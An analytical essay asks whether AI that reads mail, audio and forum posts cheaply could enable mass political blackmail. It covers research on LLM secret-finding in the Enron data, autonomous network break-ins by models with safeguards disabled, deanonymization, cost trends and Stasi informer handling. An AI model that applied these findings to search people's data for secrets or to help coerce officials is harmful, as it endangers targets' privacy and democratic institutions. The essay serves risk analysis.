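# Would AI that finds secrets cheaply expand political blackmail?

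## The argument, the objections and the steps between them

Political blackmail is the attempt to control a public official or candidate (the target) by threatening to reveal compromising material unless the target does something. Compromising material, or *kompromat* in Russian, is true information that would harm a person if it became public, such as an affair, a bribe, an undeclared debt or a recording of a private conversation. Political coercion occurs when the threat makes an official act, vote, rule or stay silent against their own judgement. A group has leverage over an official when it can change what the official does through fear of exposure or punishment.

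Political blackmail used to require people to open letters, listen to tapes and recognise the one damaging sentence among thousands of dull ones. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do that reading for very little money. The worry is that a small group with the private records of a whole parliament or court could search every member for secrets and then threaten many of them at once. The searching step is called discovery, which means finding compromising material about a person in stolen, purchased, official or public data. AI has plainly made discovery cheaper. Most of the disagreement is about the several further steps needed to turn that material into power over officials.

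### Why cheap reading might matter

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gave an early version of the first part of the argument in *AI and Mass Spying* (December 2023). He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say. Phones, credit cards and apps made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Even a government that hacked phones with help from a spyware company such as NSO Group needed staff to sort through what it collected.

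Schneier claims that AI removes this limit. A model can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows. Like human listeners, it misses things and makes mistakes. Schneier also points out that stored data lets a searcher work backwards in time. This matters a good deal for officials, since a minister's most damaging messages may date from years before anyone had a reason to watch the minister.

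Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discusses AI-enabled blackmail in *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay published in November 2025 as the written version of a conference talk. Carlini observes that criminals who write malicious software have mostly made money by encrypting every file on a computer and demanding a ransom. A language model lets them instead read every file and write a blackmail letter tailored to the owner, who might be having an affair, or have lied on a résumé or cheated in an exam. Any one of these is unlikely for a given person, but Carlini thinks it "very likely that there exists something that is blackmailable for every person", and adds that recent malware had already begun to work this way.

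The economic argument here comes from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper that Carlini co-wrote. Many computers hold something worth more to an attacker than the standard ransom. Finding it on a million machines has cost more than it would bring in, so attackers have used the one method that works on everybody. The paper argues that language models could make the search profitable. To test the reading step, Carlini and his co-authors used language models on the email of 150 people from the collapsed energy company Enron.

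Carlini's "every person" is a judgement, which the essay doesn't support with figures. It is also about extorting money from people in general, not influencing politicians. A criminal might get a few hundred pounds from a member of parliament by threatening to reveal that they cheated in an exam at sixteen, but the same threat might not change their vote on the budget.

The political half of the argument comes from a separate literature, on how AI might help a few people take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. One of their risk factors is exclusive access, in which a few people hold AI capabilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design that nobody else has. They argue that if everyone had the same tools, rival groups would keep one another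 in check.

They still expect the tools to end up in few hands. Rising training costs force developers to drop out. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the leading projects, citing security. Inside the remaining projects, ordinary staff will probably lose access to the most dangerous capabilities, while a chief executive or head of state can insist on having it. At the time, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know how wide the gap in capabilities was.

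Exclusive access seems to matter to blackmailers mainly for breaking into mailboxes, since many people can pay to have a model read them. Far fewer can break into five hundred mailboxes unnoticed, though a group whose hacking tools outmatch every defender might manage it. The tools that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe go far beyond what AI could do in April 2025, but the reading that Schneier and Carlini describe did not require such an advance.

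Hadshar made a related point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or invade a country today needs many willing helpers, which puts "a limit on how crazy your project can be". Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. Reading a legislature's private mail also needs many helpers today. A team of a hundred human readers would include people with consciences or friends at newspapers, and any of them could expose the scheme.

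The argument starts from the fact that officials, like everyone else, leave a long written and recorded trail. A small group gets hold of it and has a model read all of it, which turns up something on a large share of them. The group can then swing a close vote by blackmailing a few members rather than most of the chamber. In a house of 500 that divides 255 to 245, six members who change sides reverse the result, and on a closely divided court one judge may be enough. The outcome changes through a vote, without soldiers in the street or a cancelled election.

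Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not themselves make this argument, and blackmail is not among the routes to power they describe. They come closest in discussing wider surveillance and selective law enforcement, in which a government uses its added AI capacity to apply the law to its opponents in particular. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile of the problem for the careers organisation, does not name blackmail either. It describes hypothetical AI campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, but the inducements are money and help with re-election. The only extortion it mentions, in a footnote, is by states against other states.

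So the case about officials and their secrets combines points from separate sources. Schneier argues that reading is getting cheaper, Carlini that secrets are abundant, and the work on coups describes a small group with a motive. That work doesn't mention blackmail, but the omission is weak evidence about blackmail's importance because the writers give no reason for it. They may have considered blackmail and found it ineffective, or they may have neglected an old-fashioned method because they were focused on automated armies.

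### Why is there so little blackmail?

Katja Grace, who writes the blog *World Spirit Sock Puppet*, was not sure of ever having come across a case of blackmail, despite seeing reasons to expect some. Grace reasoned that many people have done things that would embarrass them if the details came out, that evidence is probably not hard to get, and that quite a few people seem to have no scruples. An ordinary member of the public should also hear about some fraction of the cases, because a blackmailer who means to embarrass someone properly has to tell an audience.

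If Grace is right, secrets were within reach before language models existed, and people mostly did not use them for blackmail. That would weaken the argument above, because something other than the difficulty of finding secrets must have held blackmailers back, and making the search easier would not remove that obstacle.

Grace suggests that the obstacle may be the target's reaction. Blackmail is unusually brazen, like stealing from someone who is watching. The victim knows at once what is happening and may retaliate, for instance by exposing the blackmailer. But Grace also considers the possibility that blackmail is common and stays private because blackmailers mostly set a price their victims will pay. In that case, people underestimate their chance of being blackmailed.

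A commenter on the post raised what is probably the most serious difficulty, the follow-through problem, which is that a self-interested blackmailer has no reason to carry out a threat after the target refuses. Publishing the secret would not bring in the money, and it would add legal risk and use up the blackmailer's only leverage. The blackmailer has no reason to publish after being paid either, since that would also add legal risk. A target who works this out can refuse and expect nothing to happen, so the threat is worth very little from the start.

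The commenter allowed for exceptions. A blackmailer who hopes to extort the same victim again may need to show that the threats are real. A blackmailer with several victims who know about one another can expose one to frighten the rest. The second exception should interest a parliament more, because AI that finds secrets cheaply gives blackmailers a way to get many victims.

Other replies stressed that people who hold damaging information often just publish it, in a social media post or a leak to the press. An accusation that comes with no demand is easier to believe than one from a disappointed extortionist. The accuser also avoids the disgrace of being a blackmailer and can benefit politically. That benefit matters a lot, because a party that finds something ugly about an opponent may well prefer removing the opponent to controlling them. Threats make most sense against people a group wants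 to keep in office, such as wavering allies or judges with many years left to serve. Some of the secrets AI finds will therefore come out as ordinary scandals instead of being used for blackmail.

The commenters also disagreed, in effect, about how much blackmail goes unseen. The public hears of a case only when the secret comes out, so successful blackmail is almost invisible. Even when a blackmailer carries out a threat, the result may look like another leak of unknown origin. One person knew of blackmail that had worked in complete privacy for years, but also had a rich friend who had openly revealed potentially damaging things for years with no bad consequences. Failed attempts are probably common too, since a bluff takes almost no effort, as the extortion messages in spam folders show.

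All of this evidence is impression and anecdote, mostly about private people and money. The follow-through problem also makes it harder to infer that blackmail is rare from how seldom we hear of it. If blackmailers usually give up when a target refuses, failed blackmail leaves as little trace as successful blackmail. It becomes visible only if the target speaks up, which usually means admitting that there is a secret. Grace's observation is therefore some evidence that blackmailers don't often carry out their threats in the open, but only weak evidence about the number of quiet threats. Known political cases have the same bias, because they are largely those in which somebody refused, leaked or lost control of the records.

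### The chain as a formula

The steps are easier to argue about separately. Let L be the number of officials over whom a group gains leverage. Then

L = N × f × b × k

where

- N is the number of officials whose records the group searches;
- f is the share of them on whom it finds usable material;
- b is the share of those who believe the threat and fear it;
- k is the share of those who then comply and stay silent.

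Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step, so multiplying the shares does not assume that the steps are independent. "Usable" means that the group could show proof to the target. The questions left for b are whether the group would really publish and whether the target would mind very much.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no one has measured them. A parliament has 500 members, and b and k are both 0.3. The group finds usable material on 5% of members before cheap AI reading and on 40% afterwards.

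| | f = 0.05 | f = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials searched | 500 | 500 |
| Usable material found | 25 | 200 |
| Believe and fear the threat | 7.5 | 60 |
| Comply and stay silent (L) | 2.25 | 18 |

The number of officials who can be coerced rises from about 2 to 18. In the house that divides 255 to 245, six members of the majority could reverse the result by switching sides. If the coerced members are spread across both sides in proportion, two are too few to change the outcome, but 18 would include about nine from the majority, which is more than enough.

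All of that gain came from f. A model that reads faster or more thoroughly finds material on more people, but it does not make any given official more frightened or more obedient. If Carlini is right about everybody and f reaches 1, L reaches 45, the most that better searching can achieve while b and k stay the same. The gain is also easy to lose. If b and k each fall from 0.3 to about 0.11, the group with material on 200 officials again controls roughly two.

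The value of b may fall as f rises. When searching was hard, the secrets found about the first 25 officials were presumably flagrant. The next 175 officials will include some with lesser secrets, such as the résumé and the exam. If only one in ten of those 175 takes the threat seriously, they add 175 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 5 officials, and L comes to 7.5, which is more than three times the starting figure but well below 18.

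The objection to a large N is practical. A model can read only the mailboxes that someone has stolen, bought or seized, and each additional official the group approaches may go to the police.

Two objections bear on b. The first is the follow-through problem, which gives a target reason to doubt that exposure will come. The second is normalization, which means that a scandal has less effect once the public knows that many people have done the same thing. A target then has reason not to care much about being exposed.

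An official can believe a threat, fear it, and still refuse, which is where k comes in. Let H be the harm that exposure would do to the official, and D the cost of obeying, including the risk of prosecution for it. Let p be the chance of exposure after refusing and q the chance of exposure after obeying. On a cold calculation, obeying pays only if

(p − q) × H > D

An official who puts the chance of exposure at 60 percent after refusing (p) and 50 percent after complying (q) is trading a vote for a ten-point reduction in risk. Blackmailers therefore need exclusivity, meaning that only they can reveal the secret. Without it, q stays high and a promise of silence is worth little. A political rival has a similar problem. The rival gains from publishing, which makes the threat believable but also gives the official reason to doubt that the rival would stay silent after the vote.

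The official can also use pre-emptive disclosure, which means making the secret or the threat public before the blackmailer does. The official still takes the harm, or some of it, but chooses when, and the blackmailer loses their hold. Defection is when a target or an accomplice turns against the blackmailer by refusing, reporting or leaking. In the example above, if the group approaches everyone on whom it has material, it ends up with 18 obedient officials and 182 others whom it has threatened but does not control. With f at 0.05, there were about 23 people in that position.

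Even politicians who comply need handling, which is the continuing work of instructing, checking, pressing and reassuring a coerced person. Someone who votes as told once, out of fear, may not do so again a few months later. If k is the share who comply once, the share who comply through a whole parliamentary term is presumably smaller.

Discovering more secrets can still raise b indirectly, through the exception for blackmailers with several victims. Suppose the group exposes one official as a warning, and this raises b among the others from 0.3 to 0.4. If it has material on 25 officials, it wins over fewer than one more on average (24 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.7), which hardly makes up for losing the exposed official and taking the legal risk. If it has material on 200, it wins over about six. A large stock of secrets can therefore make it worthwhile to carry out a threat when a small stock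 would not. But the warning works only if the other officials recognise the exposure as a punishment, and then they also know that someone is blackmailing the parliament and that they are not the only targets.

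## What an AI found in 150 people's email, and what a search costs

The 5% and 40% used above for f, the share of officials on whom a group finds usable material, were only illustrations. The nearest thing to a measurement is a test that Carlini and his co-authors ran on Enron's email for *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025). They wanted to know whether a model could do this kind of reading at all, so the test gives a rough price for a search but leaves f mostly unknown.

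### What the model found

The Enron collection holds about half a million emails to and from 150 employees. Researchers first searched it for secrets with a fixed form, such as passwords and card numbers, which companies already use software to catch before they leak. A conventional tool found just over 300 passwords, and about three in ten of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong. Running the conventional tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100.

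To test for secrets with no fixed form, such as affairs, the researchers sorted the mail into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the people each employee corresponded with. In one set, it correctly identified a man's extramarital affair with a coworker. It inferred that one woman was his wife because the two wrote about groceries and errands, and that another was his lover because their messages were flirtatious and they met in secret. The evidence was small cues spread across many messages, with no obvious keyword to search for.

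Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found the affair reliably. Running it on all the mail cost several thousand dollars.

Searching audio was much cheaper. A Google model processed 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, which averaged about two minutes each and totaled roughly 23 hours. It picked out three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, plus a handful of remarks about illegal acts and secret codes. In one of the three conversations, the speakers were arranging to shut down a piece of electrical equipment and invent a reason for it. The search cost at most $15, or about 65 cents per hour of recording. A person would need about three working days to listen to the recordings once.

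In one smaller test, the models worked out relatives' names, birth dates and addresses from 540 photographs one author took in 2024, and found medical information on a scanned invoice. In another, on translated documents, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin as in English, while the language model's count varied by no more than 6% across ten languages. A foreign group would no longer need many people who can read the language of the parliament it is spying on.

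The image test went worse. A model searched a million random pictures from the web and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. Most of the others were stock photos or similar images, such as pictures of mock credit cards. At about a cent per picture, the search cost roughly $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive picture found.

### One affair in 150 mailboxes

The email test doesn't show what f is, because the researchers didn't count how many of the 150 employees had something to hide. They asked the model to describe correspondents, and the affair is the example they chose to report. Nobody read the half million emails by hand to check what the model had missed. There could have been one compromised employee or forty, so f can't be assumed to be 1 in 150.

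The emails are also a poor match for what an official leaves behind today. They come from work accounts around 2001, and the paper cautions against reading much into the exact counts because people now put different things in email. Evidence of a minister's affair is more likely to be on a phone, perhaps in messages that delete themselves. I suspect a phone holds more compromising material than an old work mailbox, but it may be harder to get into, and a minister today has had more warnings about phones than an energy trader in 2001 had about email.

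The Enron mail had also been public for over twenty years. The model may have been trained on some of it, or on what other people wrote about it, which could have made the task easier than searching unpublished mail.

So the test supports the fairly narrow claim that a model could search thousands of ordinary messages, without being told which ones mattered, and find a secret that most people would want to hide. It gives no real support to Carlini's view that everyone has something blackmailable.

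### The price per person

If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, the search cost $20 per employee. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimate how fast such costs fall in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold per year. Over the 18 months from May 2025 to November 2026, that gives

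$20 ÷ 13^1.5 = $20 ÷ 46.9 ≈ $0.43

or 43 cents per person. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has rerun the Enron test at that price, and none of the tests behind the estimate involves reading people's mail. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows down. When models first reach a given score, the cost drops at a rate of 75-fold per year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for most of a year by May 2025, so the slower rates may fit it better.

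Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, cites costs falling 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. The table applies these rates to the same $20.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost per person after 18 months | Cost for 500 members |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $3.45 | $1,720 |
| 4.7-fold | $1.96 | $980 |
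| 13-fold | $0.43 | $213 |
| 24.5-fold | $0.16 | $82 |

The cost also rises with the volume of mail. The Enron collection has only about 3,300 emails per person. Searching the mail of a politician with 100,000 emails would cost thirty times as much. At the 13-fold rate, that is about $13 per politician, or $6,400 for the whole chamber.

The fall in price doesn't make much difference for a parliament, though. Searching 500 members at the original $20 each would have cost $10,000, which almost any serious political group could raise. It matters far more to ordinary criminals, who would like to search a million computers and would have needed $20 million in 2025. Carlini and his co-authors thought at the time that their attacks were still too expensive to be profitable, but a group that wanted votes instead of money could already have afforded to search a parliament.

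States could afford such a search even before AI. If a person takes 30 seconds over each email, half a million emails take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, and 500 mailboxes of the same size take about seven years. An intelligence service could assign ten people and finish within a year. The paper on the Enron test makes a similar point about hacking, saying that the models of early 2025 probably would not much help states that already had all the resources they needed. An intelligence service mainly gains secrecy from AI, because fewer employees have to know about the search. AI makes a larger difference to small groups, which could not have hired ten discreet readers.

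### Getting hold of the mail

The researchers who ran the Enron test already had the data, and they assumed that an attacker would already control the victim's computer. Someone who wants to search a whole parliament first has to gain control of several hundred computers. This part of the problem has changed a great deal during 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulation of a well-defended company network, called Zero Energy, with no planted weaknesses. The institute is the British government body that tests advanced AI models. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. As recently as April, the best result was one model getting through a small, weakly defended network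 that contained a planted route.

Break-ins of this kind are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). One break-in might yield many mailboxes if they are on the same network.

The test conditions favored the models, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The network had no cloud services or real users.

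A parliament presumably has people watching its network, and the test did not measure whether a model can avoid them. Avoiding detection matters more to blackmailers than to most thieves, because members who learn of a break-in can expect blackmail and prepare for it. The test also did not cover personal phones or private accounts with large cloud providers, where much of the material a blackmailer wants will be. On the other hand, a real network has users, who are often the easiest way in because an attacker can trick them into giving up a password. The institute regards its result as a minimum for what the models can do.

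The safeguards would stop only some groups. OpenAI keeps the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security workers, so someone with an ordinary subscription should get much less help. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and use it with no company watching. The AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability. If they keep up, anyone might be able to produce something like the Zero Energy result during 2027.

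The same applies to the reading. Carlini and his co-authors suggest that AI companies could watch for customers who use their models to hunt for blackmail material, but they concede that blackmailers could avoid this monitoring by using open models.

Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September, Alexander Martin, a reporter for The Record, wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a clear increase since September, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap open models, along with hacking tools that security testers had written for defensive work. The agency added that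 none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. That suggests that attackers are for now mostly using AI against organisations that neglect basic security, which surely include some parliaments and the offices of many politicians.

As more people gain access to these tools, a blackmailer also loses exclusive access to a target's secrets. If one group can get into a minister's mailbox for a few hundred dollars, so can a rival party, a foreign service or a teenager.

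Some groups don't need to hack anyone. A government already has tax, property and court records on its opponents, and an employee of a phone company or email provider may be able to copy data that a hacker would have to steal.

### Secrets already in public

Other compromising material is public but posted under a false name. An official may have spent years posting on a forum about drugs, debts or colleagues, and felt safe because nobody would make the effort to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much effort this now takes.

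The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. They wrote a description of each person based on that person's posts, removed names, links and anything else that pointed directly to the answer, and gave the description to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

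Another test involved people who were actually anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some of the details that could identify them. Lermen and colleagues had the agent try to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no answer key and could not be certain.

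They also built a system for matching large sets of profiles. It pulls identifying details out of people's posts, searches for similar profiles, has a model reason about the best candidates, and answers only when its confidence is high. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn page, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the older statistical methods. On a harder task, recognising the same person in different film discussion groups on Reddit, it matched only 2.8% at the same accuracy, because people reveal much less about themselves when discussing films than when discussing their jobs.

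Lermen and colleagues point out that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to a LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. A careful official with a secret account would avoid mentioning their home town or career, although it is hard to avoid every slip in ten years of posting.

They also think that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that their advantage is lower cost. The finding therefore matters less for prominent people than for everyone else. Journalists and rival parties already have reason to spend a few hours investigating a minister, but much less reason to spend them on an obscure backbencher or a provincial judge. An agent could now try to find secrets about 500 such people for $500 to $2,000 in total.

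### False alarms

In the Hacker News test, nine out of ten names were correct, which looks quite reliable. The share would be lower in a parliament, because every user in the test had a matching page to find, while most members presumably have no secret account.

Suppose 50 of the 500 members have such an account, and an agent finds the right one for 67% of them, as the agent did on Hacker News. Suppose it also attaches a wrong account to 7.4% of all members, the share of wrong names in that test. It produces about 33 correct matches and 37 false ones, so more than half of its matches are now false, even though the error rates are the same as before. The error rate for members who have no account is a guess, and a stricter threshold would lower it but miss some real accounts. But the rarer the secret, the larger the share of false alarms. This is also why the image search did so badly, since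 only a handful of its million pictures were worth finding.

False findings may not matter for ordinary extortion. Carlini and his co-authors argue that if 10% of a criminal's attempts fail because the model hallucinated a secret, the criminal loses about 10% of the income. Most of the victims don't know one another, and a man who gets a letter about an affair he never had will probably throw it away.

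Members of a parliament talk to one another and share a police force and a press gallery, so one mistaken threat can endanger the whole scheme. If each piece of material has a chance r of being true, and errors are independent, blackmailers who threaten n members have a 1 − r^n chance of making at least one false accusation.

| Share of material that is true | 20 members threatened | 200 members threatened |
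|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | almost certain |
| 95% | 64% | almost certain |
| 99% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% |

A group that needs only six votes could pursue only its twenty best cases and check each one thoroughly. To gain leverage over 200 members, a group would have to be right almost every time, and the tests so far provide no evidence that a model working alone is that accurate.

A person can check the model's conclusions. With email, this is much easier than the original search because the model can point to the messages it relied on. If checking takes three hours per member, 200 members take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. A small group can manage that, but the checker would learn the secrets and could reveal them. Falling AI prices do little to reduce the cost of checking. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued more generally that the price of completed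 work includes retries and human approval, and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year.

Some conclusions are hard to check even with plenty of time. Two colleagues who write affectionately and travel together may be lovers or just friends, and an anonymous account that appears to be a member's may belong to the member's brother. A model can compare the messages with calendars, bank records and photographs, which would settle many cases. In others, the only way to be sure is to ask someone who knows, which could alert the target.

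Threatening a member with a false accusation gains the blackmailer nothing and could expose the blackmailer. The member has no secret to protect, and has much less to lose by going to the police than someone who was guilty. The member also has a letter that proves attempted blackmail, and if it quotes private messages, investigators will know that somebody has been reading the mail.

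## Who keeps a coerced person obedient, from Stasi officers to AI agents

Even if the secret is real and a frightened official gives in, someone still has to keep the official obedient. One objection to the idea of mass blackmail is that this takes skilled people, and that a machine that reads mail can't replace them.

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran informers for almost forty years, and its officers left an unusually full record of which ways of recruiting and keeping them had worked. The comparison with blackmailing a parliament is loose, because the Stasi mostly wanted information rather than votes, and an informer who felt threatened could hardly go to the police. The case is still interesting because the Stasi knew a great deal about people's secrets but came to rely little on those secrets.

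### About fifteen informers to an officer

In October 1989 the Stasi had about 174,000 active informers, excluding those of its foreign intelligence branch. In 1988 about 12,000 officers had the job of running informers. These figures, from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's chapter in *Aktenlage*, edited by Henke and Engelmann (1995), work out to 14 or 15 informers per officer. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, a guide by the Bundesarchiv (Germany's federal archives), gives a higher total of 189,000 informers, which would make the ratio nearly 16 to one. In the department that watched the army, the ratio was about 20 to one, based on late-1980s staff and informer numbers in the Stasi Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records.

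Officially, each informer took a lot of work. The officer had to prepare every meeting, hold it in a secret flat, give detailed instructions, take a report, write up how the informer had behaved, and periodically test the informer's honesty. In a Stasi dissertation, Amm, Graessler and Schwarz (1972) estimated that an officer and one full-time lead informer together spent about 160 hours a month on this, not counting the informers the officer ran directly.

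In practice, Stasi officers skipped much of the work of handling informers. Erich Mielke, who headed the ministry for most of its existence, complained for decades that officers vetted informers superficially, met them outside the secret flats and didn't check their reports. In 1957 the ministry judged 90% of the information it received unusable. Recruiting informers had been easier. In 1954 senior officers calculated that, at the current pace, half of all East Germans would have been informers at some time by 1963.

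The Stasi also tried to save its officers' time by having trusted informers run other informers. In 1953 each lead informer was supposed to guide five or six people. At one point the target was 10 to 15, which almost nobody met, and in 1958 the ministry lowered it to 4 to 10. It dropped the targets ten years later, and in 1982 Mielke still called the work with lead informers ineffective. Using an AI handler would be another attempt to do more with fewer officers, and it would face the same difficulty, because someone would still have to supervise the handler.

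These ratios suggest that a lack of labour would not stop a small group. Six coerced members of parliament, enough to swing the vote in the earlier example, are less than half of one Stasi officer's load. The 18 in the same example would occupy one or two people, or perhaps three or four if coerced people need more attention than volunteers. It would be harder to find even two people who are good at this and whom the group can trust to keep quiet, and AI would help with that if it could do the job.

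### How rarely the Stasi used blackmail

The Stasi's internal rules for recruiting informers, *Richtlinie 1/58* (1958), listed four methods: appealing to political conviction, drawing the person in gradually, using compromising material, and offering money or other advantages. The Stasi expected people who joined from conviction to be reliable and willing, but recruiting with compromising material had often failed and had harmed the service. Officers could now use such material only on hostile people, and only if the recruitment was important, the material was strong and nothing else would work.

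The ministry's researchers took the same view of recruiting prisoners, who had less freedom to refuse than anyone. Heinz and Ruediger (1975), a Stasi thesis on the subject, recommended using compromising facts only in exceptional cases, and only when the prisoner already had at least some political conviction.

The best figures on how often officers used compromising material come from Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer who surveyed informers in the Potsdam region for a dissertation in 1967. Officers had used it to recruit only 2.5% of them, but 45% said that pressure or fear had played some part in their decision. One had agreed to avoid difficulties, and another had believed at first that the Stasi wanted to pin something on them.

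That gap makes it harder to conclude that coercion mattered little. Most of the frightened informers had received no threat, but knowing that the Stasi was asking was enough. If officials learned that somebody had read the whole parliament's mail, some might become more cautious in the same way before anyone threatened them. But they would need to know whom to please, and a private group can't imprison people as the Stasi could.

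Estimates for East German agents in the West differ enormously. In *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*, Müller-Enbergs (2023) compares the Stasi's own statistics with those of its West German opponents.

| People counted | Share who joined under threat |
|---|---|
| Agents known to West German counterintelligence, 1960 | 43% |
| East German recruitments of 1965, from West German "official sources" | 70% |
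| Active agents in the West, Stasi statistics, December 1988 | under 1% |

The West German figures come from agents whom the authorities had exposed. An agent facing trial is better off claiming blackmail than admitting to greed or belief in communism, so 43% and 70% are probably far too high. The Stasi's figure is probably too low. Its officers had reason to record conviction as the motive because their superiors preferred it, and their rules referred to a recruit's wish to "make amends" rather than to "blackmail". The 1988 figure also covers only agents who were still active, so it would miss people recruited by threat if they tended to quit early.

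Müller-Enbergs reports that in the 1950s and 1960s, compromising information ranked almost as high as political conviction in the Stasi's practical work. Officers pressured some people over their Nazi past, for example. Material rewards later took the place of compromising information. By December 1988, the foreign branch listed political conviction as the motive for 60% of its Western agents, material interests for 27% and affection for the recruiter for 7%. The Stasi had not run out of secrets by then, so it had most likely found better ways to get people to work for it.

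American evidence is similar. PERSEREC, a research center of the US Defense Department, has studied cases since 1947 of Americans who spied against their own country, and found that money and divided loyalties were much more common motives than coercion. Most of those spies had been caught, so they too would have had a reason to plead coercion.

American intelligence officers used to learn the motives for spying as MICE (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego). In a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Randy Burkett proposed replacing this with RASCLS, a list taken from the psychology of persuasion: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The new list omits coercion, and most of its items depend on a relationship between the officer and the agent, which a threat tends to spoil.

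All this evidence concerns people whom a service wanted to use for years, so it is weak evidence of how often a threat works when the blackmailer wants only one thing.

### Why obedience is harder to keep than to get

Extorting money is simple because the criminal can see whether the victim has paid, and the two need never deal with each other again. But a blackmailer who wants continuing service has to keep a frightened and resentful person working.

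One difficulty for a blackmailer is checking whether the coerced person has really obeyed. An informer who hates the work can hand in gossip, and the Stasi received a great deal of it. A vote in parliament is easier to check because it is usually public. But a minister told to bury an inquiry can do it slowly and badly, and a coerced judge can write a ruling that a higher court is sure to overturn. The blackmailer may not be able to tell whether they failed on purpose.

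Targets may also gradually stop obeying if the pressure is too weak, or go to the police, resign or have a breakdown if it is too strong. An official who resigns can no longer cast the votes the blackmailer wants. Hempel concluded that pressure and fear do not usually produce lasting compliance, and that people who feel them need special handling to be reliable.

The Stasi kept coerced informers obedient largely by replacing their fear with other motives. Müller-Enbergs reports that in the Potsdam survey, 23.4% of informers named threats and blackmail as a main reason for agreeing to inform, but only 12.6% named them as a main reason for continuing. The share who said they recognised a social need for the work rose from 60.5% to 78%. Hempel credited this change mostly to the officers. But the informers were answering a Stasi questionnaire, so some may have overstated their commitment to be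 polite, and the survey would have missed anyone who had already quit.

Recruiting one informer could take the Stasi a year, as a case in Henke and Engelmann shows. In October 1984 the Potsdam office decided that it needed a source among the local Catholic clergy's contacts. Captain Wolfram Lehmann chose a woman who had come to the Stasi's notice as a witness, and who later got the cover name "Stephana". He collected her personnel file and other informers' reports on her, and planned a series of conversations to win her trust. She agreed in October 1985, on condition that he respect her religious feelings.

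Lehmann listed her motives as making amends for a breach of the law and shared interests. So there was pressure in the background, but she still kept her appointments and delivered accurate information. Her reports and the related papers fill more than 400 sheets. Leverage of this kind can last for years when handled skillfully, but it took a trained officer a year to set up, and fear was only part of her motivation.

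Prisoners who informed on their cellmates usually stopped sooner than other Stasi informers. Müller-Enbergs reports that in the late 1980s, 68% of them informed for three months or less, while the Stasi Mediathek puts the average for informers in general at six to ten years or more. Much of that difference arose because prisoners were released or found out, not because of their motives. But 11% of the prisoner informers refused to continue because they feared for their safety, even though the Stasi could affect how long they stayed in prison.

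#### How demands build up

The earlier rule that obeying pays only if (p − q) × H > D assumed a single demand. If the official expects n demands of the same size, the condition becomes

(p − q) × H > n × D

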